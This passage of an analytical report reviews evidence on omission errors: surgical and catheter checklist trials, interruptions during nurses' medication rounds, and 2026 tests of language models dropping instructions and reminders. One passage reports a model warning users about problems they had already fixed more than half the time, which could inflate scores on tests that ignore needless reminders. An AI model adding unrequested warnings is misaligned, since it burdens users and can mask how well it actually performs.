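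The evidence suggests that a well-designed list, read aloud while both pilots look at the controls, prevents some serious omissions, but it does not justify treating a completed list as proof that every step has been done. Dismukes and Berman propose a training exercise in which an instructor secretly asks one pilot in a simulator to make a deliberate error, which the other should catch. They intend it as a way to give pilots feedback, but it could also make the benefit of checklists easier to measure, because researchers would know how many errors were planted and could count how many were caught.

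## Trials of checklists and interruption control in hospitals

Hospitals adopted checklists decades after airlines did. For a few years, researchers could compare hospital work done with and without a checklist, a comparison that aviation rules prevent. Some counted the steps that staff left out. Others counted complications and deaths, which matter more to patients but are less useful for explaining why staff left out a step.

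### Three pauses in an operation

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes its 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud at three points in the operation.

| Pause | What the team confirms | Omissions it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in, before anaesthesia | Patient's identity, consent, procedure and marked site; working pulse oximeter (a sensor for oxygen in the blood); allergies; airway; drips in place if heavy bleeding is likely | Starting anaesthesia without the checks and equipment that keep the patient safe |
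| Time out, before the first cut | Everyone's name and role; patient, site and procedure again; expected difficulties; antibiotics within the past hour; scans on display | Forgetting the antibiotic, or cutting without checking that this is the right patient and place |
| Sign out, before the patient leaves the room | Name of the procedure; counts of needles, sponges and instruments; specimen label; equipment faults; concerns about recovery | Leaving a sponge inside the patient, sending off an unlabelled specimen, or telling the recovery staff nothing |

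By the sign out, the surgeon has achieved the operation's purpose, so failing to count a sponge closely resembles leaving the original document in a photocopier.

Some items repeat work that staff should already have done from memory, as in the flow-then-check method that airlines use. Others, such as the introductions, usually happen only because the list calls for them. A hospital that adopts the list is therefore both trying to catch forgotten steps and adding new ones, which makes it harder to tell which of the two caused any improvement.

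### Counting missed steps

Haynes and his colleagues tested the checklist at eight hospitals, in places as different as Seattle and Ifakara, a town in rural Tanzania. They recorded whether staff carried out six safety steps for each of 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 patients afterwards. The table converts their figures to show how often staff missed each step.

| Step | Missed before the checklist | Missed after |
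|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the patient's airway | 36.0 per cent | 22.8 per cent |
| Using a pulse oximeter | 6.4 per cent | 3.2 per cent |
| Placing enough drips when heavy bleeding was likely | 41.9 per cent | 36.8 per cent |
| Giving antibiotics at the right time | 43.9 per cent | 17.4 per cent |
| Confirming patient, site and procedure aloud | 45.6 per cent | 7.7 per cent |
| Counting the sponges | 15.4 per cent | 5.4 per cent |
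| At least one of the six | 65.8 per cent | 43.3 per cent |

Only the change in drips was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Even with the checklist, staff missed at least one of six basic steps for more than 40% of patients.

Many of the omissions at the start were not memory lapses. Before the study, only two of the eight hospitals had a policy of confirming the patient and surgical site aloud. One hospital recorded no sponge counts for its 370 patients before the checklist, and recorded them for 92 per cent of patients afterwards. That hospital accounts for about two-thirds of all the sponge counts missed at the start. Its staff had apparently never made counting part of the procedure, so in Reason's terms the step was missing from the plan. Three hospitals also began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the ward, which would probably have helped even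 without a checklist.

The records also have a weakness, because a trained observer watched only 37.5 per cent of the operations and the surgical team filled in the form for the rest. Teams that had just learned that these steps mattered may have become more careful about recording them as well as doing them.

Researchers in the Netherlands developed a much longer checklist, the Surgical Patient Safety System (SURPASS), which follows a patient from admission to discharge and has nearly 100 items (InSight+, 2010). *Development and validation of the SURgical PAtient Safety System (SURPASS) checklist* (AHRQ PSNet, 2009) describes how the checklist's designers observed more than 170 high-risk operations to check that they had chosen the right items. They saw 593 departures from the proper process, 96 per cent of which corresponded to an item on the list. This shows that the list covers the things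 that go wrong, but not that using it prevents them.

The SURPASS form also let staff mark an item as "intercepted by checklist", meaning that the checklist had revealed a problem. Six hospitals each submitted roughly their first thousand completed forms. Staff had marked 6,312 interceptions in total, with at least one on 40.6 per cent of the 6,313 forms. After adjusting for the number of items at each stage, most interceptions occurred before and after the operation, when the patient was outside the operating room and the WHO checklist would not have applied. These figures are the closest hospitals have to a direct count of omissions caught by a checklist, but staff judged for themselves what counted, and someone might have noticed many of the problems later anyway.

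Researchers can also measure when a step is done. De Vries, Dijkstra and colleagues (2010), in *The SURgical PAtient Safety System (SURPASS) checklist optimizes timing of antibiotic prophylaxis*, found that after one Dutch hospital adopted the checklist, the average time between the antibiotic and the first cut grew from 23.9 to 29.9 minutes, and it became less common to give the drug only after surgery had begun. An antibiotic needs time to reach the tissue, so giving it late can be nearly as bad as leaving it out, and a tick on a form does not show which of the two happened.

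### A direct test in simulated emergencies

The best evidence that a checklist reduces omissions comes from a simulated operating room. In a trial published in 2013 by Alexander Arriaga and colleagues, 17 surgical teams from three American hospitals managed 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrest or massive bleeding. Each team had crisis checklists for a randomly chosen half of its emergencies and worked from memory in the rest. The researchers counted how many critical steps each team missed.

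Teams missed 23 per cent of the steps when working from memory and 6 per cent with the checklists. After adjustment for differences between scenarios and teams, the risk of missing a step was 72 per cent lower with the checklists (95 per cent confidence interval 58 to 82 per cent), and every team did better with them. In an earlier pilot, two teams missed 11 of 46 critical steps from memory and 2 of 46 with the checklists.

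Because each team served as its own comparison, differences in skill between teams cannot explain the result. However, the teams knew when they had a checklist, and the researchers scored them on the same kind of steps that the checklists contained. A crisis list also differs from the WHO checklist in that teams read each step and then do it, as pilots do in an emergency. These emergencies are so rare that a surgeon may never have managed one, and teams working from memory probably missed some steps because they did not know them well enough to recall under pressure. The trial is therefore stronger evidence about supplying knowledge at the right moment than about catching a familiar step that someone skipped without noticing.

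### Complications and deaths

If staff miss fewer steps, patients ought to do better. The main studies disagree about whether they do.

| Study | Patients with complications, before and after | Deaths, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals worldwide, WHO list | 11.0 → 7.0 per cent | 1.5 → 0.8 per cent |
| Six Dutch hospitals, SURPASS | 15.4 → 10.6 per cent | 1.5 → 0.8 per cent |
| Two Norwegian hospitals, WHO list | 19.9 → 12.4 per cent | 1.6 → 1.0 per cent |
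| 101 hospitals in Ontario, mostly a Canadian version | 3.86 → 3.82 per cent | 0.71 → 0.65 per cent |

The first row comes from Haynes's study. Both falls are too large to be chance, although the fall in deaths at the four hospitals in rich countries, from 0.9 to 0.6 per cent, could be. The study had no comparison group, so other changes at the hospitals could have caused the falls. The researchers finished within a year to limit this risk, and they note that complication rates in a large American database did not change substantially around the same time.

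The Dutch study, described in *Effects of a Safety Checklist on Surgical Patient Outcomes* (Jenkins, 2011), compared 3,760 patients treated before hospitals adopted SURPASS with 3,820 treated after. Complications fell from 27.3 to 16.7 per 100 patients (some patients had several), a difference of 10.6 with a confidence interval of 8.7 to 12.4. Five comparison hospitals that did not adopt the list saw no improvement in the same period. This makes a general trend an unlikely explanation, but the hospitals were not assigned at random, and those that took on a list of nearly 100 items may have been more determined to improve.

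Only the Norwegian study randomized when each group started using the checklist. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a stepped-wedge trial, in which every group eventually receives the treatment but the order is random. Five surgical specialties at two hospitals went three months without the checklist, then began using it one after another, three to four weeks apart. This let the researchers compare specialties that had started with those still waiting, and each specialty with its own past.

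Complications fell by 7.5 percentage points (confidence interval 5.5 to 9.5) between the 2,212 operations before the checklist and the 3,083 after it. The fall in deaths could have been due to chance. The larger headline drop in the abstract, from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent, excludes the 820 operations in which teams did not complete all three parts of the checklist. Excluding them undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, because teams that skip parts of a checklist may differ from teams that finish it, and so may their patients.

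The Norwegian trial has other weaknesses. Orthopaedic operations, which have fewer complications than heart and lung surgery, rose from 33 to 55 per cent of the total once the checklist was in use. Haugen and his colleagues adjusted for specialty, age, urgency and several other factors, and the odds of a complication were still nearly twice as high without the checklist. But their analysis treated the operations as almost independent, and the trial had only five specialties to randomize, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the published interval.

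### Ontario

In 2010 Ontario's health ministry began publishing how often each hospital used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital started using one, more than 215,000 operations in all. More than a third of the hospitals started in April 2010.

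The odds of death were 9 per cent lower after Ontario hospitals introduced the checklist, but the confidence interval runs from 20 per cent lower to 3 per cent higher. The odds of a complication were 3 per cent lower, with an interval from 10 per cent lower to 3 per cent higher. These results rule out anything like the halving of deaths in the WHO study, but a smaller effect remains possible. A separate analysis of more than 28,000 operations on children in Ontario found complications in 4.08 per cent before the checklist and 4.12 per cent after it.

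*Safety of surgery* (González Mariño, 2024) reviewed three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and all three linked the WHO checklist with fewer complications and deaths. González Mariño rated confidence in their results "critically low", the bottom grade on the scale he used, and noted that most of the underlying studies were observational and open to bias. Pooling before-and-after studies makes the estimate more precise but cannot remove a bias they all share.

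### Ticking the list without doing the work

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations after June 2010. In an editorial on the study, Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubted that teams had really carried out the checklist that often. *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, covers his editorial. Each hospital counted its own compliance, usually through a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, and the ministry published the result. This gave hospitals an incentive to count a form with every box ticked as a completed checklist.

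Studies elsewhere support the suspicion. Teams at five English hospitals used the checklist in 97 per cent of nearly 7,000 operations but completed it in only 62 per cent. Researchers who watched a smaller number of operations found that staff often gave the checks less than their full attention and read only two-thirds of the items aloud. At a Dutch hospital that made the WHO list compulsory, teams filled it in completely for 39 per cent of operations, and deaths fell only among those patients. Completing the list may not have caused that fall, because a team rushing to save a dying patient is less likely to finish the paperwork. Urbach and colleagues think this kind of selection probably explains much of the difference.

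It is possible to work out how much ticking without doing could explain. Earlier studies, pooled, put the reduction in deaths at 43 per cent and in complications at 37 per cent. Suppose that the list works that well when teams use it fully, does nothing otherwise, and that Ontario's teams used it fully 39 per cent of the time, like the Dutch hospital's. The expected falls would be:

deaths: 0.39 × 43 ≈ 17 per cent

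complications: 0.39 × 37 ≈ 14 per cent

The fall in deaths is within Ontario's confidence interval, but the fall in complications is not. For both to fit, teams would have had to use the checklist fully in only about a quarter of operations. That is possible, but it is well below the rate researchers found in England.

Poor measurement may explain some of the rest. Ontario's researchers took complications from administrative records, which showed surgical wound infections in about 0.6 per cent of patients, against 6.2 per cent in Haynes's study before the checklist. Ontario's patients were at lower risk, since three-fifths went home the same day, but a tenfold gap suggests that the records also missed many infections. Haphazard coding can hide a real improvement. Deaths are hard to miscount, and the confidence interval for deaths is consistent with a modest benefit.

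Compulsory adoption is another possible explanation. Haynes's hospitals had volunteered, and each had a local leader for the project, a full-time data collector and visits from the research team. Ontario required no formal team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of special programme or education when they introduced the checklist.

The evidence in the Ontario study is mostly against another possible explanation, that three months is too short for teams to change how they work together. Results were similar when the researchers used longer and shorter periods, and hospitals that adopted the checklist early did no better than those that adopted it late. In the WHO study, the improvement appeared even though data collection resumed in the first week of checklist use.

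### If the earlier gains came from something else

Alternatively, Ontario's result may be roughly right and the earlier studies may have exaggerated the checklist's benefit. Urbach and his colleagues give two reasons. People may do their work better when they know researchers are studying it, which is called the Hawthorne effect. Also, thousands of hospitals have introduced the checklist, so some will have improved afterwards by luck, and these are the most likely to publish. In Ontario, complications fell significantly at six of the 101 hospitals and rose significantly at three, so a study of only one of those six could have made a convincing case that the checklist worked.

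At two of the eight hospitals in Haynes's data, complications fell even though the share of patients who received all six measured steps barely changed or fell. At one, that share was 94.1 per cent before the checklist and 94.2 per cent afterwards, while complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent. At the other, the share fell from 67.1 to 63.7 per cent, and complications fell from 7.5 to 5.5 per cent. Fewer omissions among the measured steps therefore do not explain these improvements. The briefings, whose use the researchers could not measure, may have helped, or the improvements may have had little to do with the checklist.

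The Norwegian trial's results suggest the same thing. For the 820 operations in which teams did not complete the list, the published totals imply a complication rate of about 15 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for completed lists and 19.9 per cent before the checklist was introduced. Using part of the checklist may therefore be better than not using it. But the 820 include operations in which teams ignored the list entirely, so some of the improvement probably had other causes, including the shift towards orthopaedic patients.

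*Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* (Haugen, 2019), a later analysis of the trial, found that the share of operations with antibiotics before the first cut rose from 54.5 to 63.1 per cent, while infections fell from 7.4 to 3.6 per cent. If an antibiotic before the cut halves the risk of infection, giving it to another 8.6 per cent of patients should lower the infection rate only to roughly 7 per cent. Staff also used warming blankets more often, which may have helped, but that increase was no larger than the one for antibiotics.

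Teamwork could plausibly be the missing ingredient, because the checklist makes people introduce themselves and say what worries them. Haugen's group tested part of this idea and did not find the improvement in safety culture that they expected, although teams did say they could handle complex situations better. The patient studies support the claim that hospitals that introduce a checklist with effort and attention often see fewer complications, but they are much weaker evidence that complications fell because people stopped forgetting steps. Teams in simulated emergencies did omit fewer steps, but they had the list open and were reading it, and a completed form cannot prove that a team did that.

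### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

A central line is a thin tube that doctors put into a large vein to deliver drugs, and it can carry bacteria into the blood. In 2004 Sean Berenholtz and colleagues described how an intensive care unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore tackled these infections. At first, doctors followed the infection-control guidelines in 62 per cent of insertions. The hospital then gave nurses a checklist and the authority to stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. In the first month, nurses intervened in 12 of 38 insertions.

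Unlike a surgical team checking its own work against a list, the nurse watches someone else perform the step and has permission to interrupt. First officers in Berman's cockpit study, by contrast, seldom caught their captains' deviations.

Peter Pronovost and colleagues used the method in Michigan and reported the results in 2006. Their programme asked doctors to wash their hands, cover themselves and the patient with sterile barriers, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid inserting catheters in the groin where possible, and remove unneeded catheters. Units also kept the supplies together on a cart, discussed removing catheters on daily rounds, and received regular reports of their infection rates. In 103 intensive care units, the median rate fell from 2.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero within three months. The mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 over 16 to 18 months.

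The results made checklists famous in medicine, though the checklist was one part of a much larger programme. The researchers had no comparison group, and they counted infections, so their figures do not show how many fewer steps doctors omitted.

England tried to repeat Michigan's programme with one called Matching Michigan. Units joined in groups at different times, so researchers could compare those that had begun with those still waiting. Julian Bion and colleagues reported in 2013 on 215 intensive care units. In the adult units, the rate fell from 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter days in the first group to 1.48 across all groups, but it did not fall faster after staff had received the training. Infections that patients had picked up before they reached intensive care also fell over the same period, though the programme could not have prevented them.

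Bion and his colleagues concluded that the improvement was probably part of a wider trend in English hospitals, which had already been campaigning against infections for years. If the English study had compared each unit only with its own past, as Michigan's did, the programme would have looked like a clear success. This shows how much an uncontrolled before-and-after study can mislead, but it does not prove that Michigan's gains were also part of a trend, because Michigan started from a higher average infection rate and improved very quickly.

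### Interruptions on the ward

In laboratory experiments, interruptions make people forget their place. Nurses are interrupted all the time while giving out medicines. To study the effects, Westbrook, Woods and colleagues (2010), in *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity*, watched 98 nurses on six wards at two Sydney hospitals prepare and give 4,271 doses. The observers recorded interruptions and procedural failures, such as not checking the patient's identity. They identified clinical errors, such as a wrong dose, by comparing their observations with the patient's chart.

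Interruptions occurred during 53.1 per cent of the doses. Each interruption was associated with 12.1 per cent more procedural failures and 12.7 per cent more clinical errors. Medical Xpress' *Interruptions associated with medication errors by nurses* (2010) reports that the estimated risk of a major error was 2.3 per cent with no interruptions and 4.7 per cent with four.

| | No interruption | Three interruptions |
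|---|---|---|
| At least one procedural failure | 69.6 per cent | 84.6 per cent |
| At least one clinical error | 25.3 per cent | 38.9 per cent |

The table makes the effect look stronger than it was for most patients, because only 175 doses involved three interruptions. Across all interrupted doses, the study's totals give a clinical error rate of 24.7 per cent, slightly lower than the rate without interruption. The association with clinical errors therefore depends on the minority of doses with repeated interruptions and on the statistical adjustments. The difference is clearer for procedural failures, which occurred in 78.6 per cent of interrupted doses and 69.6 per cent of the rest. These failures include skipped checks, so this is what one would expect if interruptions mainly make people skip a step.

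However, the nurses were not interrupted at random. A complicated dose takes longer to prepare, which leaves more time for both interruptions and errors. More experienced nurses made as many clinical errors as others and had more procedural failures. This fits Reason's view that omissions come with skill, although these nurses may also have decided that some checks were unnecessary.

Even when they were not interrupted, nurses left out or mishandled part of the procedure for more than two-thirds of doses. A summary from Macquarie University describes interruptions as "clearly only one contributor to errors", and protecting nurses from them could remove only a small part of the problem.

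Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2017) then tested ways to protect nurses from interruptions in *Effectiveness of a ‘Do not interrupt’ bundled intervention to reduce interruptions*. They randomly assigned four of eight wards at a hospital in Adelaide to a package of measures. Nurses wore a vest while giving out medicines, staff and patients were taught not to disturb them, and the wards had reminders and ways to divert questions to someone else. At the start, nurses on the eight wards were interrupted 57 times per 100 doses, and 88 per cent of these interruptions had nothing to do with the medicine.

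On the wards with vests, unrelated interruptions fell from 50 to 34 per 100 doses. Compared with the other wards, the package removed about 15 interruptions per 100 doses, or roughly a quarter of the total. The trial did not measure errors. If interruptions cause errors at the rate found in Sydney, 15 fewer interruptions per 100 doses would cut clinical errors by about 2 per cent (0.15 × 12.7). With errors in a quarter of doses, that is one fewer error in about 200 doses. A trial would need to observe more than 100,000 doses in each group to detect a change that small reliably, and the Adelaide researchers observed 4,781.

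The nurses found the vests hot, cumbersome and time-consuming, and only 48 per cent would have supported making the package hospital policy, according to the abstract reproduced in Pedagogy's *“Do Not Interrupt” a Strategy to Prevent Medication Errors*.

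## Controlled tests of omitted instructions in language models

Language models are easier to study than surgical teams or airline crews because a researcher can run the same prompt repeatedly, change one thing about it, and check every reply with a short program. Several groups did this in 2026, often borrowing ideas from research on prospective memory. By that autumn, most of the text models they tested were no longer the strongest available, so the comparisons within each test are more useful than the error rates.

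### A format rule and a second task

*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, March 2026) tested whether models stop following a format rule when they are also given another task. It used 90 prompts from IFEval, a public collection of instructions that a program can check, with six prompts for each of 15 kinds of rule. One prompt asks for an article entirely in capital letters, and another for a song that ends with an exact phrase. Mittal gave the prompts to three models, first alone and then with a second task added at the end, and collected over 8,000 replies across all the experiments. The table shows the percentage of replies that followed the rule.

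| Second task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| Trivia question | 82.2 | 83.0 | 87.8 |
| One arithmetic problem | 83.6 | 78.5 | 81.9 |
| Three arithmetic problems | 71.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Five arithmetic problems | 66.7 | 72.2 | 70.4 |
| News article to summarise | 77.5 | 78.9 | 86.8 |

Compliance fell in every case, by between 1.1 and 19.5 points in this table (the abstract gives 2 to 21 per cent). DeepSeek and Llama both complied more often with three arithmetic problems than with one, so compliance did not fall steadily as the work grew. The five-problem figures are the least certain. The confidence interval for o4-mini's 66.7 per cent is 53.7 to 79.6, and its drop is not statistically significant. DeepSeek's drops with a single extra task are smaller but more certain.

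The drop in compliance varied greatly with the kind of rule. When Mittal added one arithmetic problem, compliance with a rule to end on an exact phrase (a terminal constraint, meaning one that applies at the very end of a response) fell by 50 points for DeepSeek and 17 points for each of the other two models. Llama's compliance with a rule to put the whole reply in the JSON data format also fell by 50 points. Compliance with prohibitions fell much less. It did not fall for any model on bans on particular words, and it fell only for DeepSeek on the ban on commas, by 11 points. Each rule was tested on six prompts in three runs, so a 50-point drop is nine replies out of 18, and the ranking of rules is more reliable than any single figure.

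Mittal's explanation is that a ban on commas applies at every word, which gives the model constant opportunities to apply it, while a closing phrase comes due hundreds of words after the instruction. If so, omitting the closing phrase is similar to leaving the original in the photocopier. But some of these failures may not involve forgetting. In one test, the model had to write a rap song about Alexander the Great that finished with "Peace!", with no words to follow. The added task was to summarise a news article. o4-mini ended the song with "Peace!" and then wrote the summary, which counted as a failure because the whole reply did not end with "Peace!" A person given both requests might well have done the same.

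Mittal examined 187 failures in which the model had done the second task correctly and had followed the rule when it stood alone. In 44 of them, the reply included the required ending but continued past it. In another 125, according to Mittal's description of the categories, the model followed the rule in one part of the reply and dropped it in another. So in about nine out of ten failures, the model may have taken the rule to cover only the first task. Some failures are clearer lapses, as when Llama, told to use only capital letters and asked a single question about ships, twice wrote "Binnacle" in ordinary letters in a reply otherwise in capitals. Compliance rose to between 90 and 100 per cent when Mittal stated the rule separately and added a reminder, but those prompts also left out the first task, so it was no longer unclear which task the rule covered.

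Mittal also reports the reverse effect, in which adding a format rule lowered o4-mini's accuracy in arithmetic from 93.3 to 85.9 per cent when it had one problem to solve. The larger drop Mittal reports, from 93 to 27 per cent, compares one problem without a rule to three problems with one. With five problems and a rule, accuracy was 53.7 per cent, about twice as high as with three, so something other than the number of problems must have affected these scores.

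### Several rules at once

In a smaller experiment, Mittal gave models up to five format rules at once, drawn from 11 kinds, and passed a reply only if it met them all. When prompts contained only format rules, all three models passed every time with one rule. With five, Llama passed 95 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 65 and o4-mini 55. Adding three arithmetic problems to the five rules lowered o4-mini to 32.5 per cent and Llama to 75, while DeepSeek stayed at 65.

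The arithmetic of the password-reset task applies here too. o4-mini met all five rules 55 per cent of the time. If its failures were independent, it would have met each rule about 89 per cent of the time (0.89^5 ≈ 0.55). Yet it never failed a rule given alone in this experiment. Either the rules interfered with each other, or the single-rule prompts happened to contain easier rules. There is some direct evidence of interference, since combining a word limit with an exact number of bullet points lowered joint success by 15 to 22 points in all three models, compared with the average pair. But Mittal ran each prompt only once, with 60 prompts per model for that pair of rules and about 20 for each of the pass rates above.

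Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested 12 models on eight rules at once, in 4,416 trials between 30 March and 16 April. The model helps engineers find out why a web application's connections timed out. In the second turn (a turn is one user message and the model's reply), it reads a policy file containing the rules. Three require it to open every reply with "STATUS:", include an incident number, and close with a fixed audit tag. The other five forbid bullet points, headings, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". After a set number of turns, the user asks for a detailed account of the incident, and a program checks that reply against all eight rules. Each combination of model, condition and conversation length had about 30 trials.

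When the user asked for the account at turn 5, Google's Gemma 4 31B broke no rules in any trial, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini broke at least one every time. GPT-4.1 broke at least one in 10 per cent of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 16 per cent. These differences between models are far larger than most of the load effects in Mittal's table. The share of trials with at least one broken rule was higher at turn 25 than at turn 5 for seven models, lower for three and unchanged for two. It went from 3 to 47 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and from 23 to 70 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku.

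### Which rules are lost as the conversation grows

Gamage focused mainly on prohibitions, which the study calls "omission constraints". A model breaks one by including something it was told to leave out, so these violations are not omission errors. In Mistral Large 3, compliance with prohibitions fell from 73 per cent at turn 5 to 33 per cent at turn 16, while compliance with requirements stayed at 100 per cent.

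The first pair of figures refers only to the ban on bullet points. Mistral followed it in 22 of 30 trials at turn 5, 10 at turn 16 and 6 at turn 25. Its compliance with the bans on headings, the first person and "however" never dropped below 87 per cent, while compliance with the ban on code blocks fell to 53 per cent by the end. Two requirements held at 100 per cent throughout, and compliance with the closing tag requirement ranged from 93 to 100 per cent.

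Gamage reports results for individual rules for only four of the 12 models. In the table below, the second and third columns show the published rates, in per cent, averaged over all six conversation lengths. The last two columns show the rates for single rules from turn 5 to turn 25.

| Model | Three requirements | Five prohibitions | No bullet points | Closing tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 99 | 82 | 73 → 20 | 100 → 100 |
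| Nemotron Super 120B | 84 | 91 | 77 → 63 | 43 → 87 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 79 | 85 | 60 → 10 | 47 → 33 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100 | 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

Only Mistral's results fit the paper's title well. On average, Nemotron and Qwen followed the prohibitions more often than the requirements. Qwen's results match Gamage's claim about the direction of change, since its average compliance over the conversation fell from 92 to 79 per cent for prohibitions and stayed near 80 for requirements. But more than three-quarters of that fall came from the prohibition on bullet points. Qwen also left out the closing tag more than half the time at every conversation length. Nemotron omitted the incident number in 63 per cent of trials at turn 5, but improved in longer conversations until it always included the number.

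In the introduction, Gamage puts the probability that chance produced the difference between prohibitions and requirements below one in a billion for each of three models. In the results section, the probability is that low only for Mistral, and is about one in 63,000 for Nemotron and one in 1,000 for Qwen.

Gamage thinks that as text accumulates, the model gives less weight to the policy file. To test this, some trials added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B also had trials with filler, 20 dull descriptions of monitoring probes that were slightly longer. The filler did 38 per cent as much harm as the cloud tools in Gemini and none in Llama, so length alone does not explain the harm. Tools that look relevant to the job may distract a model more than filler does. But neither model has rule-by-rule results, so the experiment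 cannot explain what happened to Mistral's bullet points.

The model may also be copying its own earlier replies. Once it has opened a few replies with "STATUS:", its context contains examples to follow. Obeying a ban on bullet points leaves no such examples, while a single bulleted list at turn 10 gives the model a violation to copy at turn 16. Gamage accepts that the design cannot separate this effect from the fading influence of the policy file. Copying does not easily explain why Qwen kept dropping the closing tag, which should also leave examples to copy. Gamage's claim that the tag leaves no visible trace is hard to follow, since the tag is text in the reply like the other two requirements.

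### Why the two studies disagree

Mittal found that models followed prohibitions well and did worst on requirements for endings. Gamage drew nearly the opposite conclusion about prohibitions, but the two studies' results are close where they tested similar rules. Models obeyed Mittal's bans on chosen words at or near 100 per cent of the time, and all four of Gamage's models obeyed the ban on "however" at least 90 per cent of the time at every length. Some models in both studies were weak on endings, and Qwen did worst by far on the closing tag.

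The conflict between the studies is therefore about bullet points. Mittal tested a rule asking for an exact number of them, though not a ban, and DeepSeek's compliance with that rule fell by 44 points. In one failure, o4-mini listed three names for a black and white dog as three bullet points, as asked, and then set out its arithmetic in four more. In both studies, models wrote bullet points that a rule excluded where a list is a natural way to write, such as in step-by-step arithmetic or a full account of an incident. Neither task particularly calls for the word "however". How strongly a task encourages breaking a rule may predict failure better than whether the rule is a requirement or a prohibition.

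Gamage tried to rule out difficulty as an explanation by labelling the ban on bullet points and the requirement to repeat the incident number from the policy file as equally hard. But only the ban on bullet points goes against a model's habits, and that seems to be the difference that matters.

The designs differ in other ways. Mittal's models wrote a single reply shortly after reading the rule, with no earlier replies of their own to copy, whereas Gamage's had up to 25 turns in which to start breaking it. In the main experiment, Mittal's models had one rule, and it was sometimes unclear when it applied. Gamage's had eight, and the three requirements explicitly applied to every response. The only model in both studies is Llama 3.3 70B, for which Gamage has no rule-by-rule results. The habit explanation is therefore a guess based on comparing two quite different experiments. Someone could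 test it by telling one copy of a model always to use bullet points and another never to use them, then asking both for some answers that suit a list and some that do not.

### Recalling a fact and acting on it

A model that breaks a rule may have lost the information, or may have it and fail to use it at the right time. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) was designed to distinguish these two failures. In one scenario, a user mentions that their cello is in the boot of a taxi, talks about other things, and later says that they have arrived. A good assistant would mention the cello at that point. For comparison, the researchers added a question to the end of the same conversation, asking where the cello was.

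GPT-4o answered the direct questions correctly at least 98 per cent of the time, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens. It gave the unprompted reminder more than 90 per cent of the time when the conversation contained only the two relevant exchanges, but less than 40 per cent of the time at 100,000 tokens. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, which reasons at length before answering, fell from 96 to 44 per cent over the same range. GPT-4o evidently still had access to the information, as does the person who would immediately remember the photocopier if asked.

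However, the user with the cello never asked for a reminder, so a silent model might have failed to recognise that one was wanted. Zhang and colleagues checked this with GPT-4.1 by changing only the early message, so that the user asked for a heads-up if they forgot. In scenarios about keeping track of objects and settings, the reminder rate rose from 57.4 to 100 per cent in conversations averaging 2,500 tokens, and from 31.5 to 80.6 per cent at 40,000 tokens. Much of the original gap therefore came from models not volunteering help. The second figure in each pair is the better guide to dropped requirements, because a requirement is something the user stated.

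In the same scenarios, GPT-4.1 often left out a reminder the user had explicitly requested when the last message also asked for something else. It gave the reminder 60.2 per cent of the time in the shorter conversations and 40.7 per cent at 40,000 tokens. Competing work had a much stronger effect here than Mittal found on format rules, perhaps because the reminder is unrelated to the new request and the answer seems complete without it.

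The test also included conversations in which the user had already dealt with the problem, so the right response was to say nothing about it. The table shows the percentage of correct responses from each of four models in conversations of ordinary length.

| Model | Reminder needed | Reminder needed, with another request | No reminder needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.9 | 22.3 | 82.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4 | 36.7 | 76.8 |
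| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 92.8 | 64.1 | 62.6 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 98.2 | 91.6 | 43.9 |

The models that remembered best also gave the most needless reminders. When users had already fixed a problem, GPT-5.2 still warned them about it more than half the time. Some of its success may therefore reflect a tendency to give reminders whether or not they are needed, which would look like excellent memory in a test that did not count needless reminders, as the last column does. Its results in the main comparison go only to 40,000 tokens, where it still gave 92.6 per cent of the simple reminders. GPT-4o's steep decline should not be taken as typical of newer models.

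Accuracy also depended on the kind of scenario. When the last message bore on a general rule the user had stated earlier, accuracy stayed at about 90 per cent even at 100,000 tokens. The last message in these scenarios usually repeated words from the rule. Accuracy fell sharply in the scenarios about objects, times and suspended tasks, where the earlier and last messages shared no content words in more than 94 per cent of cases.

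Zhang and colleagues also had the Qwen3 model solve a problem from a 2025 mathematics competition between the early fact and the final message. The model gave about 76 per cent of the reminders after solutions of around 3,000 tokens, and about 40 per cent after solutions of around 50,000. They propose that remembering measures a model's spare capacity. As evidence, they report that after solutions of 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, the model gave the reminder 47.1 per cent of the time when its answer was correct (272 cases) and 37.8 per cent when it was wrong (143 cases). A gap that large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time, so it is weaker evidence than they suggest, though the decline with length is much clearer.

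GPT-4o judged whether the replies in all these tests contained a proper reminder, and it was also one of the models tested. The researchers checked a sample of its judgements against those of human experts.

### A simulated week

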